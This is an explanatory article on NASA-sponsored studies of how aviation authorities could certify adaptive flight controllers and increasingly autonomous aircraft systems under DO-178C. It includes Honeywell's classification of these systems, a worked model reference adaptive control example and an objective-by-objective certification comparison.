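# NASA-sponsored contractor studies on certifying adaptive and increasingly autonomous aircraft systems

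## How aircraft software is approved, and why NASA commissioned the studies

In the 2010s NASA contracted four firms to study how an aviation authority could approve aircraft software that learns, or that takes over part of a pilot's judgement. Honeywell and Rockwell Collins build aircraft electronics, while Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT) and SRI International do research. Their reports cover adaptive systems and increasingly autonomous systems. An adaptive system, such as a flight controller that retunes itself after damage to a wing, changes its behaviour through active feedback to reach a goal when the system or its surroundings change. An increasingly autonomous system, such as an automated co-pilot, takes over decisions a pilot used to make, while usually still working with people.

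Engineers had worked on adaptive flight control since at least the 1960s, and the military had used it, but no commercial aircraft used such controllers, according to *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016). *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) attributed this to certification, because nobody had decided how an authority should approve such software.

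### The standards

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft under Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The regulations set the level of safety an aircraft must meet, and developers mostly use industry standards for the engineering method.

ARP4754A, which the engineering society SAE published in 2010, governs the development of the aircraft and its systems. Engineers start from the functions the aircraft has to perform and derive requirements for hardware and software. ARP4761 governs the safety assessment that runs alongside, in which engineers work out how each function could fail, how bad the result would be and how likely it is. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B of 1992 in 2011, governs the software itself. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the DO-178C committee had instructions to stay compatible with DO-178B, so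 the new edition updates the older text without rewriting it. Several of the studies therefore treat the two editions together.

Developers are not required to use DO-178C. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, though a developer who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. Europe's regulator, EASA, takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). Jacklin observed, however, that in practice people generally treated DO-178B's guidelines as requirements because nobody had defined an alternative.

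### One requirement, from aircraft to code

In an invented and much simplified example, a safety assessment finds that a crew might try to land with the gear up. The engineers therefore write a system requirement that the aircraft shall warn the crew if it descends below 500 feet with the gear not locked down.

The software team turns this into a high-level requirement for what the software must do. It must switch the warning on within half a second of receiving a descent signal, an altitude reading under 500 feet and a gear-not-locked signal together. The team then writes low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. These require the software to read the three inputs twenty times a second, each time setting the warning to "off" and then to "on" if all three conditions are true, which takes a few lines of code.

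At each step, the developer must show that the new text complies with the text above it, that it is accurate and consistent, and that every item traces back to its origin. The system requirement does not include the figure of twenty times a second. Under DO-178C, such an addition is a derived requirement, and the software team must send it back to the safety assessors to check whether it creates a new hazard.

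Testers then write tests from the requirements. One pair of tests checks that, during a descent with the gear unlocked, the program gives a warning at 499 feet but not at 501. Robustness tests use abnormal values, such as an altitude of minus 9,000 feet. The team must also show that the finished program works on the computer the aircraft will carry.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, insists that it is a check on how thorough the testing was, not a form of testing itself. Suppose the programmer had left in a line that silences the warning when the flaps are up. No requirement mentions flaps, so the tests may never run that line. Coverage analysis would then expose it, and someone would have to justify it or remove it. A 2012 Rockwell Collins briefing described the general aim as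 demonstrating that software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

The coverage a developer needs depends on how dangerous a failure would be. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and one test with all three conditions true achieves this in the example. Decision coverage also requires the decision to come out false, so it takes a second test. The most demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. Testing every combination would take eight. For a decision with twenty conditions, testing every combination would take over a million tests, while modified condition/decision coverage would take twenty-one. Holloway reports that the committee behind DO-178B adopted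 the measure as a compromise for this reason. He found little published rationale for the two weaker measures beyond the committee's view that they were sufficient.

### Levels, supplements and formal methods

Design assurance levels grade software by the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). DO-178C requires developers to show numbered results, called objectives, for every level except E. Level D has objectives for the high-level requirements and the finished program but none for structural coverage. Level C adds low-level requirements, source code and statement coverage. Level B adds decision coverage and, for some objectives, requires checking by someone who did not do the work. Level A adds further independence and modified condition/decision coverage. The levels are assigned in the system-level process, for which LDRA, a maker of software-testing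 tools, now cites a later edition, ARP4754B.

DO-178C came with three supplements: DO-331 for model-based development, in which engineers specify and simulate behaviour in models before they have final code; DO-332 for object-oriented technology; and DO-333 for formal methods. Each adds, modifies or deletes parts of the core text for its technique, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. A separate document, DO-330, covers tools. If a developer relies on a program to produce certification evidence, someone generally has to show that the program is dependable. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* calls this step qualification.

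Formal methods are mathematical techniques that show a property holds for every case a model covers. For the gear warning, a model checker would search every state that a model of the software can reach for one in which the aircraft is low and descending, the gear is unlocked and the warning is off. Theorem proving reaches such a result by logical deduction, and abstract interpretation does so by analysing a simplified description of the program's behaviour. The reliability of all these results depends on the accuracy of the model. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied all three methods to a flight guidance system to illustrate the evidence each could supply, but did not attempt a complete certification.

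### The assumption underneath

None of this evidence shows directly that the software is safe. Holloway spells out the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. If the requirements given to the software team already cover everything needed for safety, then software that meets them is safe enough, and the team only has to show that it is correct. The right requirements are meant to come from the system and safety processes. When Holloway wrote, soon after DO-178C appeared, nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error. That record is less clear since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both, a flight-control function acted on a false reading from one sensor and pushed the nose down, much as its designers had specified.

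According to Wilkinson and colleagues, safety assurance rests on a more basic premise, that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) say more strictly that specification and verification must be complete before operation. The gear warning easily meets this condition. The requirement specifies the behaviour, the tester predicts a warning at 499 feet, and the test verifies it.

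In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) argue that such prediction is credible only if both the system and the world around it are predictable. Traditional aircraft nearly meet this condition because their world consists of well-understood physics such as the flow of air over a wing, simple devices such as flaps, other computers, and trained, disciplined people.

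Software that learns in flight does not fit this approval process. Its learning component adjusts parameters, such as how strongly the controller reacts to an error, in response to measurements made during the flight. These parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many values. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that no review, test or conventional analysis can show that the software meets its requirements at all of them. The correct output is also harder to predict. Suppose the gear warning learned its own altitude threshold from earlier landings. A tester who enters an altitude of 480 feet cannot say whether the software should give a warning without knowing the threshold it has learned, and in a real adaptive controller the learned state may not be observable.

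### Jacklin's list of gaps

Jacklin, of NASA's Ames Research Center, had described much of this problem in 2008, five years before Honeywell's first report. He condensed DO-178B into a table of 25 items and marked six that he thought were harder to satisfy for adaptive software than for ordinary software: the performance requirements, the software requirements (including derived ones), the verification plan, the test cases, the data collected over the software's life cycle, and the overall plan for certification. He judged that the other 19, including coding standards and configuration management, posed no special problem. The table is one engineer's reading of the standard, and Jacklin acknowledged that his account of the gaps might be incomplete, since nobody had yet taken a learning controller through certification.

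He left out gain scheduling, a limited form of adaptation already in service. Engineers compute sets of controller settings in advance for particular speeds, altitudes and configurations, and the flight computer picks the right set. They can test each set as an ordinary controller. The method fails for damage and upsets because nobody can list every way a wing might break.

For the remaining controllers, the first difficulty is writing requirements. An engineer can specify a conventional controller by its gain margin and phase margin, which measure how much extra amplification or delay it can tolerate before it becomes unstable. These margins lose their usual meaning when the controller keeps changing its own gains. Jacklin also wanted a clear statement of what a successful adaptive controller does, including whether it is always active or runs only when the pilot switches it on. A pilot-activated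 aid might qualify for a lower safety category.

Verification was the larger gap. Jacklin found no procedure that could reliably show that a learning algorithm converges to a correct solution quickly enough. For example, an algorithm needs six independent equations to determine the weights of an artificial neuron that combines six weighted inputs into one output, and two sensors that measure the same motion on the same wing do not provide two independent equations. The problem gets worse once the controller has nearly removed the error, because the algorithm then has little left to learn from and may start fitting its weights to sensor noise and diverge. Engineers can inject a small disturbance to keep the learning reliable, which makes the flight somewhat less steady, or they can switch learning off when the error is small.

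Lyapunov's method, the usual way to prove stability, offers a partial answer. Let *x* be the aircraft's departure from its undisturbed state, and suppose d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, where the matrix *A* describes how the aircraft responds. The engineer looks for a positive-definite matrix *P*, which makes the energy-like quantity *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* positive whenever *x* is not zero. *V* changes at the rate *x*ᵀ(*A*ᵀ*P* + *PA*)*x*. If *A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* = −*Q*, with *Q* also positive-definite, then *V* must keep falling and the disturbance dies away.

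Jacklin accepted the theory but doubted its value for certification. The proof depends on knowing *A*, but the adaptive controller is there to handle damage to the aircraft, which changes *A*. The proof also doesn't guarantee how fast the controller learns, and one that learns too slowly is no use in an emergency. He also worried that officials who cannot follow a proof may not give it much credit.

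Jacklin expected high-fidelity simulation to play a larger role, but simulating every combination of parameter values soon becomes impractical. Three parameters with five test values each need 125 runs (his text gives 243, apparently by calculating 3⁵ instead of 5³), and ten such parameters need nearly ten million. Testing fewer values leaves large regions unexplored, and certification authorities often look for failure rates below one in a billion. NASA was developing search tools that steer simulations towards conditions likely to cause instability. Another option was to monitor the controller's health in flight, an early form of the idea behind runtime assurance.

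DO-178B also calls for developers to plan their verification before they write code, whereas control engineers tend to go straight to simulation and adjust the design until it works. The record of what failed gets lost, along with some of the life-cycle data that certification requires. Adaptive controllers also make redundancy harder. Critical systems often compare two dissimilar programs that do the same job, but two adaptive controllers could take different paths to the same result and disagree until they reach it.

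Some developers disputed that there was a gap, arguing that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin conceded that a company could write all the required documents, but replied that DO-178B has no measure of whether their contents are adequate. The FAA and the engineering representatives it designates must judge that, and they had no precedent for adaptive control. This seems right, but it means that part of the problem is a lack of experience, which no standard can supply in advance.

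### The reports and who paid for them

Even so, interest in adaptive software was growing. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, named intelligent and adaptive systems as one of five themes common to its 51 high-priority challenges for civil aeronautics. Planners of NextGen, the overhaul of American air traffic control, also expected to use adaptive technology. NASA had a project to keep aircraft controllable after damage or loss of a control surface. Jacklin pointed out that researchers on such projects could show that a controller worked in a narrow set of conditions and leave others to develop a version that could be certified.

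The FAA initiated and paid for the first of the studies under an agreement with NASA's Langley Research Center. Langley carried out the opening phase, on terminology and the state of machine learning. Honeywell carried out the next phase as Langley's subcontractor, with instructions to use DO-178B and DO-178C as much as possible. NASA published Honeywell's findings in June 2013 as a contractor report, *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013). Its abstract attributes the difficulty of certifying adaptive systems to requirements-based testing, which assumes that software does not adapt. In April 2016 the FAA published a fuller report on both phases, written by the three Honeywell authors and Kurt Woodham of NASA Langley.

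Under a NASA contract, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, two from Rockwell Collins and three from SIFT, surveyed a range of adaptive and artificial-intelligence algorithms and the certification problems each would raise, whereas Honeywell had concentrated on one example controller. Their report appeared in March 2015.

In January 2016 NASA held a two-day workshop in San Diego for manufacturers, academics and government bodies. Four NASA researchers published the results that May in *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016). They reported that current certification standards did not adequately address a system's ability to learn. Many participants wanted verification to concentrate on what a system must never do, because designers cannot predict everything it will do. Several suggested licensing autonomous systems, much as authorities test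 and license human drivers. Participants disagreed about whether to certify an aircraft's airworthiness or its use in a particular mission, and one asked why safety modules had to be deterministic when pilots are not. The organisers chose these findings themselves and did not present them as comprehensive.

The workshop also identified teamwork between people and machines as the largest barrier to writing standards for increasingly autonomous systems. Devesh Bhatt of Honeywell told the meeting that humans are bad at monitoring and that automation should work as a colleague. He later wrote a NASA-funded study of that arrangement with four Honeywell colleagues and John Rushby of SRI, completed in May 2018. In that study, Alves and colleagues examined an airliner with a reduced crew, in which software does part of a pilot's job. The safety argument for a conventional autopilot relies on a human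 who can disconnect it and fly, but with fewer pilots aboard, nobody may be free to do so. They also warned that structural coverage may give little insight into a neural network, since tests can run every line of its code without showing whether the numbers it has learned are right.

None of these reports is policy. NASA describes its contractor reports as the findings of the firms and grantees it sponsors, and the FAA stated in its 2016 report that the contents did not constitute FAA policy. The FAA had, however, asked for material it could use to develop policy, guidance and training. A manufacturer that followed every recommendation would still have needed the FAA to accept the resulting evidence.

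## Honeywell's classification of adaptive systems and its example flight controller

The FAA study first had to define which systems count as adaptive. Langley's search for definitions grew into a review of machine learning with 206 references. Honeywell condensed that review into a classification, then chose one kind of flight controller to analyse in detail.

### Adaptation as active feedback

Langley's definition depends on active feedback. Wilkinson and colleagues break feedback into four steps: the system collects measurements, analyses them, decides what to do and acts. Conventional flight software can repeat these steps too, but it chooses among responses that engineers worked out beforehand. An adaptive system alters its own parameters, measures the effect and alters them again, continuing in flight the adjustment that engineers would normally finish at the design stage.

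Gain scheduling is conventional by this distinction. Suppose a controller needs a gain of 4 at 150 knots and 2 at 300 knots, because the control surfaces have more effect at higher speed. The schedule stores both values, and at 225 knots the computer interpolates a gain of 3. If damage halves the effect of the elevator, the computer still uses 3 at 225 knots, because the schedule depends only on airspeed. An adaptive controller compares the aircraft's response with the expected one and, when the response is too weak, raises the gain, perhaps towards 6, without any information about the damage itself.

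Engineers choose fixed settings conservatively so that they work across a range of conditions, so they are usually ideal in none of them. An adaptive controller can tune itself to the conditions it meets. However, it may bring no benefit where engineers already know the aircraft's behaviour well, and it may be less robust than fixed settings if it takes a long time to settle. It is also harder to predict, because engineers need its learning history to work out a learned gain, whereas they can work out a scheduled gain from the airspeed.

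The definition covers software that adapts only during development, such as a network that engineers train to measure fuel and then freeze. Wilkinson and colleagues call a system fully adaptive if it adapts continuously in operation, and partially adaptive if it adapts only from time to time.

Wilkinson and colleagues left the word "deterministic" out of the definition, although the study's terms of reference had asked for a contrast between adaptive and deterministic systems. A deterministic system has no randomness, so the same input and starting state always give the same output. Ordinary avionics do not strictly meet this standard, because sensors are noisy and a program that runs several threads at once may interleave them differently each time. The varying order does no harm if the whole calculation finishes before its deadline. An adaptive controller can be deterministic, and Honeywell's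 example is, for anyone who knows its full starting state, including the values it has learned. A tester who cannot see those values gains little from knowing that the controller is deterministic. The study therefore asked how well engineers can understand, predict and verify the effects of adaptation.

The older term still has some use as design advice. In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (2018), Nguyen, who led an advanced control group at NASA's Ames Research Center, recommends removing avoidable sources of randomness, such as random initial weights in a neural network, but acknowledges that turbulence and other random processes remain.

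### What adapts, when and where, and how

Honeywell's taxonomy sorts adaptive systems by three questions. The table lists the main options and shows where the flight controller that Honeywell later analysed fits.

| Question | Main options | Honeywell's flight controller |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts? | Control, monitoring or planning; within control, the system may identify parameters, identify the structure of a model or reallocate control | The parameters of a flight controller |
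| When and where? | Continuously or on a trigger; on board or elsewhere | Learns on board throughout the flight, but uses the results only after a trigger |
| How? | Supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning; with or without bounds | Supervised learning within set ranges |

In supervised learning, the algorithm compares its output with a target. During development, the target comes from examples that pair inputs with correct outputs. In flight, it can come from a model of how the aircraft should respond. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns without a target, for instance by grouping similar engine readings. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and keeps those that yield the most total reward, although the reward may come long after the action that led to it. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that supervised learning generally poses the fewest verification problems.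 One likely reason is that engineers can always measure how far the system's output is from its target.

Honeywell considered a general assessment of adaptive software infeasible because the options combine in so many ways. Its detailed findings therefore apply to one type of controller, though the authors thought their recommendations would probably apply to others.

### How the risk grows with the task

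The danger depends heavily on how the system's results are used. Monitoring is the least dangerous use. An algorithm that checks recorded engine data for early signs of wear usually runs on the ground, where people can review a finding before acting on it. The same applies to a planning algorithm that proposes routes before departure. If either runs in flight, false alarms and missed warnings matter more, especially if the results trigger an automatic response. A planner used in flight also needs both a monitor and a fallback.

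In parameter estimation, the aircraft uses the learned values as it operates. If an algorithm estimates a quantity that affects only efficiency, engineers can set a safe range and have the computer switch to a fixed value, such as the middle of the range, whenever the estimate leaves that range. They must still show that the sudden switch does no harm.

That protection is weaker when the estimate feeds a flight controller. An estimate can lie inside the permitted range and still be wrong enough to reduce the controller's robustness. The jump to the fallback value can itself upset the aircraft.

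Control reconfiguration, where the algorithm sets the controller's gains directly from the aircraft's response, is the hardest case to approve. Wilkinson and colleagues note that it may be the only way to keep an aircraft stable after a change far outside the designers' assumptions. But engineers may then be unable to set safe limits on the gains, and there may be no conventional controller to fall back on. The safety case may rest entirely on analysis completed before the aircraft entered service.

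Some learning techniques add their own hazards. A neural network that grows new neurons in flight could become too large to finish its calculations on time. A program that rewrites its own structure or reassigns computing resources could make another function miss a deadline. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions partly at random, cannot guarantee a result, and Wilkinson and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would propose using them on board a civil aircraft.

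### Architectures for adaptive control

Most of the architectures in the study add an outer feedback loop to an ordinary controller. The inner loop moves the control surfaces, and the outer loop changes how the inner loop behaves.

In model reference adaptive control, engineers supply a reference model, which is a set of equations for the response they want. The algorithm adjusts the gains directly until the aircraft's response matches the model's, so this method is called direct adaptation. In model identification adaptive control, the algorithm builds its own model of the aircraft from measurements, for example by estimating aerodynamic coefficients, and a separate calculation turns the estimates into gains. This indirect method suits cases where engineers cannot write a reference model in advance, but it works only if the algorithm can estimate the relevant characteristics from the aircraft's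 motion. Nguyen also describes hybrids of the two methods.

Model-free control combines estimation and control in one process. It needs little advance knowledge beyond a reasonable estimate of the delay between input and response, but the resulting controller is complex and has few places to attach a monitor. Adaptive augmentation keeps a fixed controller and adds a separate correction to its commands. This looks attractive for certification because the fixed controller remains in place if the monitor switches the correction off.

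In all these designs, a high learning rate lets the controller adapt quickly but can cause violent transients, while a low one is steadier but may be too slow to help. Nguyen's briefing shows the same trade-off, with controllers tolerating less delay as their learning rates rise. L1 adaptive control separates the speed of adaptation from robustness, so designers can make adaptation as fast as the hardware allows without making the controller less robust. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend it several times and rely on work by its developers, Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan, for its guarantees.

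### A one-variable example

A small model shows both the appeal of model reference adaptive control and its main weakness. Let *x* be the departure of the aircraft from steady flight, and write *x*′ for its rate of change. Suppose

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*,

where *u* is the control input and *a* describes the aircraft. If *a* is positive, a disturbance grows unless the controller acts. The controller applies *u* = −*kx* + *r*, where *r* is the pilot's command and *k* is a gain. The reference model is

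*x*ₘ′ = −2*x*ₘ + *r*,

so engineers want disturbances to die away at a rate of 2. With *a* = 1, the actual response is *x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x* + *r*. It matches the model when 1 − *k* = −2, which makes the ideal gain 3.

The controller does not know *a*, so it adjusts *k* from the error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ by the rule

*k*′ = γ*ex*,

where γ is the learning rate. If *x* is positive and higher than it should be, *e* is positive too, so *k* rises and the controller pushes back harder.

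Subtracting the reference model from the actual response gives *e*′ = −2*e* − (*k* − 3)*x*. An engineer can now apply Lyapunov's method to the quantity

*V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − 3)²/(2γ),

which combines the error in the response with the error in the gain. When the engineer works out how *V* changes, the terms containing *k* − 3 cancel, and *V*′ = −2*e*² remains. *V* can never rise, so *e* and *k* both stay within limits. Nor can it fall below zero, so the total of *e*² over time is finite, and for any bounded command *e* must die away.

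The proof does not show that *k* reaches 3. The update stops whenever *e* or *x* is zero, whatever the gain. Suppose the pilot gives no command, the reference model starts at zero, *k* starts at 0 and γ is 1. Then *e* equals *x*, and γ*x*² + (*k* − 1)² stays constant. As *x* decays to zero, *k* settles at 1 + √(1 + *x*₀²), where *x*₀ is the size of the initial disturbance. A disturbance of 1 leaves *k* at about 2.41, and a disturbance of 3 leaves it at about 4.16. The error vanishes in both cases, as proved, but two identical aircraft that met different gusts would end up with different controllers.

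The proof also doesn't cover how the aircraft behaves before *x* settles. With an initial disturbance of 0.1, the aircraft remains unstable until *k* passes 1, by which time *x* has grown to about 1. Raising γ to 100 limits the peak to 0.14. This illustrates Jacklin's complaint that a stability proof does not show that a controller learns quickly enough.

In this example, a steady, nonzero command from the pilot is enough to correct the wrong gain. With *r* constant, *x* settles at *r*/2, and it can stay there only if *k* is exactly 3. Controllers with more gains need more varied signals to find them all, a condition control theorists call persistent excitation. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (Wang, Baldi and van Waarde, 2026) explains that without noise the tracking error can vanish whatever the data, but in the classical theory the gains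 reach their ideal values only if the signals meet this condition.

Sensor noise makes this gap hazardous. In the example without a command, a noisy sensor reports *x* + *n*, where *n* is the noise. The controller multiplies the reported error by the reported *x*, and since both equal *x* + *n*, the update becomes *k*′ = γ(*x* + *n*)². This is never negative, so *k* can only rise. With γ = 1 and rapid noise of typical size 0.1, *k* rises by roughly 0.01 per second even after the original disturbance has gone. Regular commands would pull *k* back towards 3, so the drift is worst when there are few commands.

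A high gain is harmless in the equations as written, but real aircraft have delays between a command and its effect. With a delay of a tenth of a second, this loop becomes unstable once *k* passes about 15. The drift would bring *k* to that value in about twenty minutes, and the pilot might notice nothing wrong until then.

Researchers found this weakness in the early 1980s. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the algorithms of the time contained operators with infinite gain, so even small disturbances could eventually excite fast motions missing from the designers' model. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a slow drift into instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. Nguyen calls adaptive control inherently non-robust and cites the crash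 of NASA's X-15 research aircraft.

Engineers have several remedies, each with a drawback. Leakage constantly pulls the gain towards a chosen value, which prevents runaway but also keeps the gain away from its ideal value. A dead zone stops learning when the error is small enough to be noise, so small real errors also go uncorrected. Projection holds the gain inside a fixed range. In the example, a range of 2 to 10 would keep the loop stable even with the delay, but only if *a* stays near 1. If damage raised *a* to 4, gains between 2 and 4 would leave the aircraft unstable. Nguyen notes that bounding methods in general make the controller more robust but less accurate at following commands, and that stability can still fail if the aircraft changes substantially.

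Wang and colleagues have since reduced the dependence on exciting signals. Their algorithm combines live measurements with earlier recordings. Even with noise, the gains converge to values whose remaining error can be calculated. They also give an exact condition on the noise level under which the final controller is guaranteed to be stable. The result applies to a linear system with fixed but unknown dynamics, and the recordings must contain enough information about that system. If an aircraft has just lost part of a wing, recordings from before the damage do not describe its new dynamics.

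### The controller Honeywell chose

Honeywell chose a flight controller partly because adaptive control had already been used outside civil aviation. NASA and the US Air Force had used it in the Mission Adaptive Wing project on an F-111, Boeing was using it in production of a guided bomb, and Rockwell Collins had demonstrated it on a small unmanned version of the F/A-18. In January 2018, Nguyen reported that nobody had yet certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace.

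The team also wanted a design that engineers could limit at the system level and represent accurately in a model that software tools could analyse. Wilkinson and colleagues excluded genetic algorithms and self-modifying programs because they appeared extremely difficult to model. They left out gain scheduling because standard methods already cover it. They also excluded networks trained in advance and then frozen.

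The resulting example is a generalised design that nobody built or flew for the study. It contains a model of the expected response and a learning process that calculates new operating parameters from measurements of the aircraft. The controller keeps its settings fixed except when a trigger causes it to adopt the new parameters. The trigger might be a pilot command, a detected failure or an alert from the vehicle health management system, which monitors components such as sensors, hydraulics and control surfaces.

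This arrangement narrows the problem considerably because, if the trigger doesn't activate during a flight, the aircraft uses only settings that conventional methods can check. But the trigger becomes critical to safety, since a false alert switches a healthy aircraft to learned gains and a missed one leaves a damaged aircraft with the wrong controller.

Honeywell began with two safety requirements. First, parameters may change only within preset ranges that guarantee stability and controllability. Controllability means that the available controls can still bring the aircraft to the state the pilot wants, which a jammed actuator may make impossible regardless of what the software has learned. Second, the control error must converge to approximately zero, within an arbitrarily small bound, in finite time. Wilkinson and colleagues consider both requirements essential for any certifiable flight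 controller, adaptive or not, but concede that some adaptive algorithms may have difficulty meeting them.

Engineers can meet the requirement for preset ranges only if they can find such ranges, and the earlier Langley phase of the same study had cautioned that this might be infeasible for control reconfiguration after a major change. Honeywell's example therefore covers adaptation within known limits better than it covers the severe, unforeseen damage that motivated much of the research. The limits would have to hold for every kind of damage the designers intend to handle. To set them, the designers would need a list of such damage, which Jacklin considered impossible to complete.

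Jacklin had found a gap in verifying that learned parameters converge correctly and in time, and according to Nguyen it was still open in 2018. Honeywell's convergence requirement is easier to state because it concerns the control error rather than the parameters. However, the one-variable example shows that the error can go to zero while the gain is still wrong, so the safety argument has to depend largely on the requirement on ranges.

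American airworthiness rules for large aircraft require behaviour that a flight test can show, such as heavy damping of short-period pitch oscillations and a return towards the original speed after a disturbance. They do not mention gain and phase margins, the measures that Jacklin had found ill-suited to adaptive controllers. A manufacturer can therefore try to show the required behaviour with an adaptive controller, although a test with one set of learned gains gives little evidence of how the aircraft would behave with another.

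### Five safety objectives for the whole system

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that software assurance alone cannot make an adaptive system safe. Before the software team starts work, the system designers have to establish properties that the controller must have and write them as verifiable requirements. Honeywell therefore set five safety objectives for the example controller, with techniques for meeting each. The next stage of the study uses them in an objective-by-objective comparison with DO-178C.

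**Stability and convergence by design.** During development, engineers must show that both the learning algorithm and the complete control loop are stable and converge. They document and check the assumptions behind their analysis, such as linear aircraft response or continuous controller updates. They also set limits on flight conditions, learned values, convergence time and computing resources, and specify what the system should do if a monitor detects a violation.

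The assumptions matter because a proof can fail if they don't hold. In the one-variable example, *V* is guaranteed to decrease only if the gain changes continuously. A flight computer changes the gain in steps, which introduces errors that grow with the learning rate.

Honeywell's main techniques are mathematical models, formal methods and controller designs with proven properties, such as L1. The same models can help engineers choose a learning rate, generate monitors automatically and predict the correct test results, which testers of an adaptive controller would otherwise not know. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) gives an example of such a proof for a direct model reference controller meant for flight in adverse conditions. Tiwari wrote the assumptions and guarantees as templates with unknown coefficients, then used the program QEPCAD to look for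 coefficients that make the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do. Jacklin's objection still applies, since someone has to show that a damaged aircraft satisfies the assumptions.

**Stability and convergence in flight.** Since the assumptions may fail, the system must also check during flight that the controller remains stable and continues to converge. Range limiters restrict the inputs and the learned values. A confidence tool measures how well a neural network's weights have converged, and an envelope tool predicts regions of instability so that the aircraft can avoid them. Another monitor starts the recovery procedure if the controller stops converging, breaches one of the assumptions or runs short of computing resources.

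It is difficult to decide when a monitor should raise an alarm. Nguyen notes that Lyapunov theory can show that a system is stable but not how close it is to instability. A monitor needs some measure of that distance to act in time, and Nguyen lists what to monitor and how to interpret it among the open problems.

The adaptive function should take over only when the aircraft needs it. Honeywell proposes mechanisms that engage and disengage it based on the health management system and the confidence and envelope tools. A hydraulic failure could require adaptation while the confidence tool blocks it because the learned values have not settled. Honeywell does not say what should happen then. If the fixed controller cannot handle the failure, both options are unsafe, and the designers have to decide in advance which risk is smaller.

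Switching between controllers must not jolt the aircraft. If *x* is 0.5 and the gain jumps from 3 to 5, the control input jumps from −1.5 to −2.5. A fader spreads this change over a short period by blending the two commands. Honeywell also suggests letting the controller learn before the switch is triggered, so that it already has useful values and does not need to shake the aircraft deliberately to obtain them. This works best for gradual changes. After sudden damage, the values learned beforehand describe the intact aircraft, so the controller has to learn again while it is already controlling the aircraft.

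Pilots complicate these transitions because they react to the change in handling while the controller responds to their inputs. Nguyen reports that NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme encountered pilot-induced oscillations in the mid-2000s, in which the pilot's corrections sustained the motion they were meant to stop.

The controller must not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution when the flight provides little useful information. Honeywell proposes a dead band on the inputs to the learning process, so that the controller learns only when there is a meaningful command and response. Alternatively, the controller could use Bayesian reasoning, which weighs new evidence against what the system already has, and update its parameters only when the signals are informative enough.

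In the one-variable example, a dead band of 0.2 would stop the drift as long as the reported value stayed below 0.2, but it would also stop the controller from correcting a real error of 0.15. A controller with a wide dead band therefore cannot meet Honeywell's starting requirement that the control error converge to an arbitrarily small value. The designers would have to choose a tolerance large enough to exclude noise and then show that the aircraft is safe with an error of that size.

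## Honeywell's comparison of the adaptive controller with DO-178C, objective by objective

After setting five safety objectives for its example controller, the Honeywell team went through the software objectives in DO-178C. For each one, it recorded the purpose, why a learning controller makes it harder to meet, and what evidence might meet it. Wilkinson and colleagues published the result as a 17-page appendix. It covers development, verification and tool qualification but omits planning, configuration management and quality assurance, although two of Jacklin's six problem items were planning documents.

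Many rows of the appendix combine several objectives. The rows cover 49 objectives in total, and Honeywell judged 39 of them harder for the example controller.

| What the developer must show | Objectives | Honeywell's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and source code exist, including derived requirements | 5 | Harder |
| Each level complies with the one above | 6 | Harder |
| Each level is accurate and consistent | 4 | Harder |
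| The software suits the target computer | 4 | Harder |
| Each level is verifiable | 4 | Harder |
| Each level traces to the one above | 3 | Harder |
| The algorithms are accurate | 2 | Harder |
| The finished program meets its requirements and is robust | 4 | Harder |
| The test procedures are correct | 1 | Harder |
| Tests cover the requirements, parameter data and code structure | 6 | Harder |
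| Each level conforms to standards | 4 | Might not be harder |
| The program exists, its partitions hold, its integration is complete, and its test results are correct | 4 | Not harder, or possibly not |
| Tests cover the links between components, and someone has checked code added by the compiler | 2 | Blank |

Jacklin had marked only six of 25 items. The share is higher in Honeywell's comparison partly because its appendix counts the same difficulty at every stage. Reviewers who cannot tell whether the high-level requirements preserve stability will have the same trouble with the low-level requirements and the source code. Most of the 39 objectives were marked because reviewers cannot judge stability by reading requirements or code, or because the controller might learn more values than anyone can test.

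### Carrying stability down to the code

Review works for the gear warning because each part of the system requirement corresponds to a recognisable piece of code. A reviewer can also check each step of the one-variable controller's gain update against a low-level requirement, but these checks do not show that the loop is stable, because stability depends on all the steps together, on the aircraft, and on how often the computer repeats the steps.

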